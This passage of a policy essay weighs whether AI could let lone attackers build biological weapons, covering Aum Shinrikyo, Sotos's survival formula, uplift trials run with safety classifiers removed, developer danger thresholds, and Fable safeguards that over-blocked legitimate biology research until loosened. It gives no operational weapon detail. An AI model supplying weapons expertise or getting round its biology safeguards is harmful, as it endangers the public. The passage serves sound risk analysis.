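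The head of the programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work on viruses, but he had no practical feel for working with bacteria, which the project required. The cult was also badly organised. Its leaders followed Asahara's whims and quickly lost interest in technical problems. In 1990, after police arrested three of them over a land purchase, they expected a raid and dismantled their own facilities. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, several others would still have stopped it. Asahara apparently came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

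Aum had much more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers the launch of the report, where Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. But chemical weapons can't reproduce, so they harm only the people exposed to them.

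Aum's failure supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, but it is only one case, and Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might get further. The police also did worryingly little to stop the programme. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum's lack of skill did more to protect Tokyo than any lack of determination, since the cult kept trying for years despite its failures.

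That protection doesn't work against someone who already has the skill, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did if the FBI was right. According to War on the Rocks, states were also held back by disgust, a treaty ban and the risk that a disease they released would come back to harm them. None of these would necessarily deter someone who wanted as many people as possible to die.

### Which weapon AI resembles

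An AI model is most like a nuclear weapon while its developer is training it, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. An individual could not build a large training centre at home.

A trained model can be copied like a recipe. Someone who downloads it needs only a small fraction of the hardware the developer used to train it, and can rent that hardware by the hour. In one way, a model is more useful to an attacker than a recipe, because anyone who copies it also gets whatever expertise it has and can keep asking it questions. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the recipe but still needed the people who wrote it on site.

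The developer of a hosted model can see each request and refuse it. Neither nuclear nor biological weapons had this safeguard, and downloaded models don't have it either. The closest precedent is in biology, where companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. An AI developer may see much more than that, since a long conversation can reveal what somebody is trying to do.

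Much of AI's danger comes from making other weapons easier to build, since AI is not itself a weapon except when used for hacking. It would help more with some weapons than with others. Someone trying to build a nuclear bomb would still need fissile material such as plutonium, which AI advice can't supply. In biology the barrier is expertise, which AI models do provide. How far they can lower that barrier depends on the kind of expertise.

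The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies this division to the misuse of AI. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but usually don't, such as tips shared between colleagues in a laboratory. Somatic knowledge is physical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Communal knowledge belongs to a group.

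AI should be best at supplying the weak kind of tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can already provide some tacit knowledge and can help users with problems in real time by video and audio. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone manual skill. According to George Mason University's 2024 summary of an interview with her, she also argues that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. She points out that people made similar predictions about DNA synthesis and CRISPR.

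Other experts think the barrier is already weakening. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, who wrote that the obstacles to biological weapons are "falling apart". Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told 80,000 Hours that some AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria worked better than natural ones. Skilled scientists built those viruses in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show what a beginner could do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still counts hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, but it also reports an analysis that considers this barrier overstated and found that leading models could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure.

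Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about bad advice will weaken as models make fewer mistakes. Her point about manual skill is stronger, at least until machines do more of the laboratory work. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position, in which AI could gradually lower the barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Her point about communal knowledge is the hardest to judge. She is surely right that no individual can hold everything a team knows, but a group of AI agents can share what it learns instantly and never breaks up. The agents would still have to learn it first, and much of what the Soviet teams knew came from years of failed experiments.

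### The nonproliferation analogy and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, is the most detailed attempt to apply the nuclear precedent to AI. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check where the chips are, and the chips could report their location and shut down if moved to the wrong country. Governments would also help protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and developers would screen requests as DNA companies screen orders.

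They argue for starting with chips because computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them. The three expect attackers to have the advantage in biology and against power grids and water systems, whose operators may take years to install security updates. They therefore want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists rather than rely on defences alone.

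Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Smugglers have already taken many restricted chips to China, other countries will learn to make good ones, and better methods let developers do more with less computing power. The last point is perhaps the most damaging to the analogy, because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb that is about the same for everyone, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably can't prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls provide a delay, and they say what matters is how that time is used.

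They also point out that AI has countless peaceful uses, so few governments would accept controls as strict as those on plutonium. They argue too that owning even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This argument works better for states than for lone attackers. An attacker stuck at one difficult step may need only a model good enough to help with that step, and a downloadable model that can do so will remain useful to the attacker even after newer ones have made it obsolete for everyone else.

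Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) criticised plans to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and found that many of them recognise the limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history is quite like a developer publishing a model's weights. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because failures of nuclear security are instructive. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, which suggests that plans that depend on keeping weights secret for long may fail.

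The analogy seems sound for training new models but poor for models that are already public. Decisions about whether to publish a model show the difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates that model's biological-weapons risk as limited, partly because it adds so little to what existing open-weight models can do and partly because of practical barriers outside the model. This is reasonable for a single model, but if every developer compares its model with those already available, the baseline can keep rising even though no single release looks dangerous. A state that gave plutonium to another country could not use this excuse, because each transfer would increase the number of bombs that somebody could build.

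## How many people would do it: motive, ability and the arithmetic

AI may put a catastrophic weapon within reach of more people, but very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and many of those who do are bad at long, difficult projects. People who worry about this risk reply that a few such people are enough to cause a catastrophe, and that AI could do the difficult work for them.

### The apocalyptic residual

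Bostrom argues that a large population is likely to contain an apocalyptic residual, meaning people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Any randomly chosen person, he reasons, has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan to extort money or curiosity about what would happen. By the law of large numbers, a small chance per person becomes a fairly predictable number of people in a large population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today.

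That figure is a guess, not based on any survey or count. The residual also has no fixed size, because the number of willing people depends on what they would have to do. More people would press a button in a moment of rage than would work in secret for a year. So a technology that makes an attack easier increases the number of people willing to carry it out, as well as the number able to. Bostrom adds that the first such attack would make the idea familiar everywhere.

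Bostrom doubts that persuasion could help much. He estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk from an easily made weapon of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. One might be enough if the weapon could kill everybody, while a weapon that killed a million people at a time would take many more. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number required lies between the old total and half of it. That interval covers about 10 percent of the possibilities if they span three orders of magnitude, and 5 percent if they span six. He is more hopeful about the first few years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory could use it and their employers could screen them.

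In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to how people come to join the residual. He proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies produce a significant fraction of it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are. But if Ćirković is right about the cause, the mass surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could itself produce some attackers.

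Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that at least a handful of people will want to exterminate humanity, but are reassured by how hard it would be to do alone. Almost every route they examine would be much easier for a group than for one person, and the members of a group would usually all have to share the motive. Few ideologies could persuade several people to end the world together. One group, RISE, set out to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened. Recruits went to the authorities, and in 1972 Chicago police arrested the two students who led the group.

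Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the chance of terrorists causing a catastrophe on this scale is extremely low in the near to medium term. That conclusion would be much less reassuring if one person could use a downloaded AI model to do the work of the rest of a terrorist group.

### Whether skilled people are less likely to attack

Amodei suggests that the ability to commit mass murder and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. The "disturbed loner" who might want to release one can carry out a school shooting but doesn't have the training for anything more. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability without the years of study.

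If AI makes more people capable of an attack, the expected number of attackers could grow faster than the number of capable people. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100,000 experts can make a weapon and one in ten million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI then gives the same ability to ten million ordinary people, of whom one in a million would use it, the expected number rises to 10. The number of capable people has grown 100-fold, but the expected number of attackers has grown 1,000-fold, because the newcomers were not selected for stability and are ten times as likely to use the weapon.

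Amodei names three exceptions to the correlation, all famous partly because they were so unusual. One was Theodore Kaczynski, who earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. He sent or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, and the FBI took nearly 20 years to catch him. He was intelligent and patient, and he wanted industrial civilisation to collapse. But his training was in the wrong field, and his homemade bombs killed three people. AI might do more for someone like Kaczynski than for the disturbed loner, because he would have had the discipline to follow its advice.

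Bruce Ivins was an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from, and Amodei says only that Ivins "seems to have" been responsible. If he was, a government laboratory employed an unstable man with expert skill and a supply of anthrax. But some of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

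Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had the motive but didn't need the technical skill himself because he could recruit followers who had it, including doctors and chemists. His biological programme failed for technical reasons, and a similar leader in future might hope that AI would supply what Asahara's biologists lacked.

Amodei notes that none of these attackers used a contagious agent, and says this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one. That is doubtful for Ivins, whose institute also worked on plague and Ebola. If he sent the letters, he may not have wanted to start an epidemic. Three cases can't show how strong the correlation is, because we would also need to know how many people with similar skills never attacked anyone.

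START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has broader evidence. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's list of 541 identified people who used or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons between 1932 and 2024, excluding those who acted for states. START knows the education of only 148 of them, and 54 of those had done some postgraduate study. This seems to count against Amodei's correlation, but newspapers and courts are probably more likely to mention an attacker's education when the attacker is a scientist.

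The deadliest cases fit his view better. Twelve individuals on the list each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and START knows of only one who had an advanced education. Binder also finds that these attackers generally lack much chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated attempts to use biological agents have been extremely rare and have occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders. So far, people with ordinary skills have done most of the killing, using simple chemicals and poisons.

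### What lone attackers have wanted

Most people who have sought such weapons alone had no interest in the fate of civilisation. Of the 184 people on START's list who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives and only about 25 had known ideological motives. In a separate START collection of criminal cases, many attackers harmed the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. Some caused many casualties through ignorance or indifference.

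Earlier work on the same kind of data reached similar conclusions. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, compared lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. The lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent. Pinson said that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Narrow or self-absorbed causes motivated them more than collective religious or nationalist ones did. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* gives some of the figures, from 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Religious organisations were behind 56 percent of the events involving formal groups, while religion motivated only 14 to 18 percent of attacks by lone actors and cells. About 51 percent of the lone actors' and cells' events ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for organisations.

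Some lone actors do have political aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right plots with these weapons as mostly the work of people acting alone.

Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities. This could mean that lone attackers don't want to kill millions, or that they plan only what they think they can do and may plan something worse when they can do more. The records don't show which explanation is right, because they describe people who had only crude tools.

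"Unstable" and "disturbed" are also easy to misread as "mentally ill". The great majority of people with mental illness are never violent, and a common estimate is that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4 percent of violence in the United States. In a study of mass murders, Brucato and colleagues found that 11 percent of the killers had a recorded history of psychotic symptoms, such as delusions or hallucinations. The figure was 8 percent for those who used guns and 18 percent for those who didn't. Screening people for a diagnosis would therefore miss most future killers and wrongly flag a vast number of harmless people.

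### Who might want to end the world

*Agential Risks*, by the philosopher Torres (2016), asks who would press a "doomsday button" in a future where everybody had one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to accept dying and also want everyone else to die. This rules out nearly all governments and most terrorists, because their goals require humanity to survive. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

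Four human types remain, along with a possible superintelligent AI. Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some radical environmentalists think nature would be better off without people. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, and a few might conclude that killing everyone is the surest way to do so. The last type, which Torres calls idiosyncratic, consists of people who have private grievances or simply want to kill as many others as possible.

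The negative utilitarians are so far a theoretical danger, since Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group or person who has explicitly adopted the view. Torres thinks the idiosyncratic type is probably the most numerous, and history has examples of it. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 wanted to match the Oklahoma City bombing. They shot 13 people dead, but they had also placed propane bombs in the cafeteria, which failed to explode while 488 students were there. Poor workmanship limited the death toll far more than restraint did, which is what worries Amodei. Torres thinks they would have pressed the button. This is plausible but can't be proved, because people who hate their school don't necessarily hate the human race.

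An attacker's aim also affects the choice of weapon. Kaczynski wanted civilisation to collapse but didn't want humanity to die out, so he would have had no use for a weapon that killed everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later paper by Torres, therefore sorts people by motive and by four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. People can want devastation in Bostrom's sense without wanting extinction, so the size of the residual depends on which goals are counted.

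### The objection from patience

Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears, though one he has rarely heard, is that an AI model could be useful for making a biological weapon without any would-be killer choosing to use it that way. A pathogen might well infect its maker. It doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it is hard to aim at specific people. The work could also take months, even with an AI giving instructions at every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

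Amodei answers that this is "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none. Committed terrorists have been patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. Advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who now have no reason to use a plague. He also thinks that someone will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, and that this has to happen only once.

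People who mainly want to kill will often switch to whatever is easier. START has identified 32 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. But an angry loner can be very patient. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder whom Torres also discusses, spent more than a year turning a bulldozer into an armoured tank because of a zoning dispute. In 2004 he drove it through his town for over two hours, wrecking buildings, and then shot himself, but nobody else died.

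The patience required probably does lower the number of likely attackers a good deal, at least while the work takes months. It will give less protection as AI takes over more of the work, because supervising a project takes less patience than carrying it out. Amodei's point that an attack has to happen only once applies to successful attacks, so the odds of success matter as much as whether anyone wants to attack.

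### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and military officer, turned the argument into a formula. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, was trying to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations in space. Suppose that *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that one person doesn't do it in one year is 1 − *p*. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody does it in *t* years is

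S(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) ≈ e^(−*Npt*).

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The annual hazard, meaning the probability of the catastrophe in a given year, is then about *Np* as long as *Np* is itself small. Setting S(*t*) to one half gives the median survival time, by which the catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened:

*t* = ln 2 / (*Np*) ≈ 0.69 / (*Np*).

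To estimate *N*, Sotos searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The articles had about 1.56 million authors, of whom roughly 180,000 had written five or more. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) multiplies the smaller number by a *p* of one in a million. The product *Np* is 0.18, which gives civilisation a median survival of just over 3.8 years.

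Sotos also considers the case where knowledge isn't enough and an attacker would need a billion dollars to hire scientists and buy equipment. At the time, 2,755 people and families had that much money, so at the same *p* the median rises to about 251 years. But a billionaire who hired a large staff wouldn't be acting alone.

The formula also explains the second paper's title. With 3,000 capable people, the median is 231 years, and adding one hostile superintelligence with the same *p* as everyone else shortens it by only 28 days. Software that raised the number of capable people to 30,000 would cut the median to 23 years. Sotos therefore worries more about ordinary programs that make biology easier than about a hostile superintelligence. A superintelligence might be far more likely to attack than a biologist, and Sotos accounts for this by counting it as many people. One with a 5 percent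 chance of attacking each year would add as much risk as 50,000 biologists.

### Checking the model against a decade

Sotos's count of authors ends in 2015, and nobody has ended civilisation with an engineered plague in the ten years since. With 180,000 capable people and a *p* of one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes in ten years is 1.8, and the chance of none is e^(−1.8), or about 17 percent. A decade without one is therefore evidence against these inputs, but too weak to refute them. If one in a million and one in 100 million seemed equally likely values for *p* at the start, the probability of the higher one should now fall from 50 percent to about 14 percent.

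Higher values of *p* fit the record much less well. Sotos suggests that one in a million is probably too low. If *p* were one in 100,000, the expected number of catastrophes in a decade would be 18, and the chance of a decade with none would be about one in 66 million. Either *p* isn't that high or far fewer than 180,000 people have the ability.

We can't tell from the clean decade whether few people are willing or few are able, because it limits only the product of the two numbers. If AI gives more people the ability, that may be tolerable if the world has been safe because hardly anybody is willing, but it could be disastrous if the world has been safe because hardly anybody is able.

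### What the model assumes

Sotos's first estimate of *N* treats publishing papers as proof of capability. But many people who publish genetics papers analyse data or treat patients, and most have never worked with a dangerous pathogen. The evidence on tacit knowledge suggests that even excellent biologists would need years to learn weapons work. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the 2018 paper used the 180,000 only to show how many people might exploit a technique not yet discovered. By Sotos's own definition, a person counts only if they can make the weapon and spread it widely enough to end civilisation, so the true number today could be zero.

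The value of *p* is a guess, but airline pilots provide a rough check on it. They are skilled and screened by their employers, and each could kill hundreds of passengers on any working day. Investigators have blamed about five airliner crashes since 1990 on a pilot's deliberate act, though some of these findings are disputed. If about 200,000 airline pilots were working in a typical year, the rate is a little under one deliberate crash per million pilots per year. One in a million therefore seems realistic for a destructive act that takes minutes. Someone making a plague would have to stay committed for months, so the figure for biologists is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

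Sotos also assumes that every attack succeeds. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, Sotos's *p* would be 100 times smaller for the same number of attempts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a more realistic formula, in which expected harm is the rate of attempts times their chance of success times the severity of the result. They think AI help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, but they are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because physical barriers remain.

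Police intervention makes less difference than one might expect. START has recorded 593 mostly ideological events involving these weapons since 1990, and in 284 of them someone attacked or tried to. In the rest, the police intervened or the plotters gave up. If the same share of plague plots ended early, the hazard would fall by about half, and a median of 3.8 years would become 7.7. Failure after the attack began has mattered more. Those 284 attacks killed at least 546 people, or about two per attack. None since 2011 has involved a biological agent other than a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person.

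People also don't act independently of one another. Mass shooters copy earlier shooters, and one spectacular plague attack could inspire others. Attackers also face the same obstacles. If no recipe that a small team could follow would produce a civilisation-ending plague, all 180,000 people will fail, however many of them try. If there is a 50 percent chance that no such recipe works, the chance of a decade without such a plague rises from 17 percent to about 58 percent, even with Sotos's other numbers.

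Differences between people matter less, because the hazard is roughly the sum of everyone's individual chances. But one very dangerous person can dominate that sum. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 percent annual chance of attacking, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2. *p* should also include accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who can press a doomsday button, each with a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of disaster within a decade is then over 99 percent.

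The next table shows how much the results depend on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

| Capable people | Annual chance for each | Median survival | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 3.85 years | 83% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 100 million | 385 years | 1.8% |
| 1,800 | 1 in a million | 385 years | 1.8% |
| 1,800 | 1 in 100 million | 38,500 years | 0.02% |
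| 2,755 | 1 in a million | 251 years | 2.7% |
| 2,755 | 1 in 100 million | 25,000 years | 0.03% |

Reasonable people could defend any row, so we can't use the model to tell whether catastrophe is close. It is more useful for comparing the effects of changes. In the model, making 100 times as many people capable has the same effect as making each capable person 100 times as dangerous, and AI could plausibly do some of both.

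Neither number is likely to stay constant. Sotos shows that if *N* grows at a continuous rate *r*, a median of *t* years shrinks to ln(1 + *rt*)/*r*. At 2 percent growth a year, 251 years becomes about 90. If the number of capable people doubled every year, as it might if AI supplied the missing skill, 251 years would become seven and a half. Better defences would reduce *N* by removing people whose attacks can no longer succeed. If the hazard began at the billionaires' level and fell by 10 percent every year, the chance of this catastrophe ever happening would be less than 3 percent.

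## What AI has added so far: trials, tests and real cases

The risk from lone attackers depends largely on how many people can attack, and AI could raise that number. Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to measure whether it does, at first mostly with written planning and research tasks. They use the term *uplift* for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. If 10 in 100 people would succeed with only a search engine, and 20 in 100 with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is twofold.

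The starting chance of success matters as much as the ratio. A twofold uplift raises a chance of one in ten to one in five, but a chance of one in a million only to one in 500,000. Uplift also covers only the people who try, so it leaves out any extra attempts people make because AI makes an attack look feasible.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set exams for AI models, watch beginners do harmless laboratory work, ask specialists for forecasts and investigate people who have misused AI. So far, the models have done much better in exams than beginners using them have done in the laboratory.

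### Exams and laboratory work

The cheapest method is to test what a model knows. In April 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems virologists face at work. Virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

Such a score shows that a model has expert knowledge, but a beginner using it may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

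The participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Those with AI could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block help with dangerous biology. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

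The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
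| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For growing cells, it was below 0.05 only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks. Hong and colleagues added the model after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes its estimates weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen in advance.

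There were other signs that AI helped a little. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

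The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances, although a tripling looks unlikely. The result is fairly strong evidence against a tenfold effect, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

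The results also bear on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to finish the core tasks, even though they were given an equipped laboratory and supplies, didn't have to hide, and had some tasks that were easier than the real work. An attacker could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks, but we can't infer from the results how patient they would be, because the volunteers were paid to turn up.

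### Why Anthropic reported a larger effect

Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that, according to Anthropic's measurements, models as of mid-2025 might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This more worrying estimate seems to conflict with the laboratory trial's results, even though the trial involved some of the same models.

Anthropic had run its own trial, but it tested only planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that people using that model had scored about two and a half times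 as high as those without it. The institute listed no comparable trials at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Both findings can be right, because AI may be much better at improving a written plan than at helping someone carry it out. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since people with AI asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues also couldn't rule out a doubling, and Amodei qualified his claim with "perhaps".

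AI could double a beginner's overall chance of success without helping with the laboratory work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a beginner has a 20 percent chance of producing a workable plan and then a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 1 in 500. If AI doubles only the chance of a workable plan, the overall chance rises to 1 in 250, and the beginner still almost always fails.

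The planning trial is weak evidence for any particular number, because the groups were tiny and a plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence about what beginners can do.

Both trials are also out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Such a model may not make the same errors about DNA as the models of mid-2025.

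### How developers rate their newest models

Developers test each new model before release and decide whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons, which would normally take rare expertise to develop. OpenAI distinguishes between its "High" and "Critical" levels in a similar way.

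The lower thresholds matter most for the argument about lone attackers, because they concern people without expert skill. Both companies already treat leading models as having crossed them, partly as a precaution, since neither has shown that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help.

Anthropic has found CB-2 harder to judge. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below that level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, reasoning that the model's recurring weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts.

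Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult research problems. Of the 16 people who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

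These are experts' estimates, not a comparison with people who lacked the model. They suggest that AI now saves specialists a lot of time, but that good judgement is still scarce. That would help someone like Bruce Ivins, who already had the skill, more than an angry beginner.

Developers also decide for themselves what counts as crossing a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but says such assessments ultimately come down to "vibes", and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons, so verdicts from before and after it may not be comparable.

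OpenAI has released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specially trained for biology. OpenAI rates it High but not Critical, and reports that it does useful biological work better than the general model it came from.

Safeguards also keep the public from using everything a model can do. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and as Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Fable's safeguards also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. An ordinary user therefore gets less help with dangerous work than the threshold assessments suggest, unless they get around the safeguards or find an open-weight model that is good enough.

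### What forecasters expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, about AI and epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3 percent and 14 percent.

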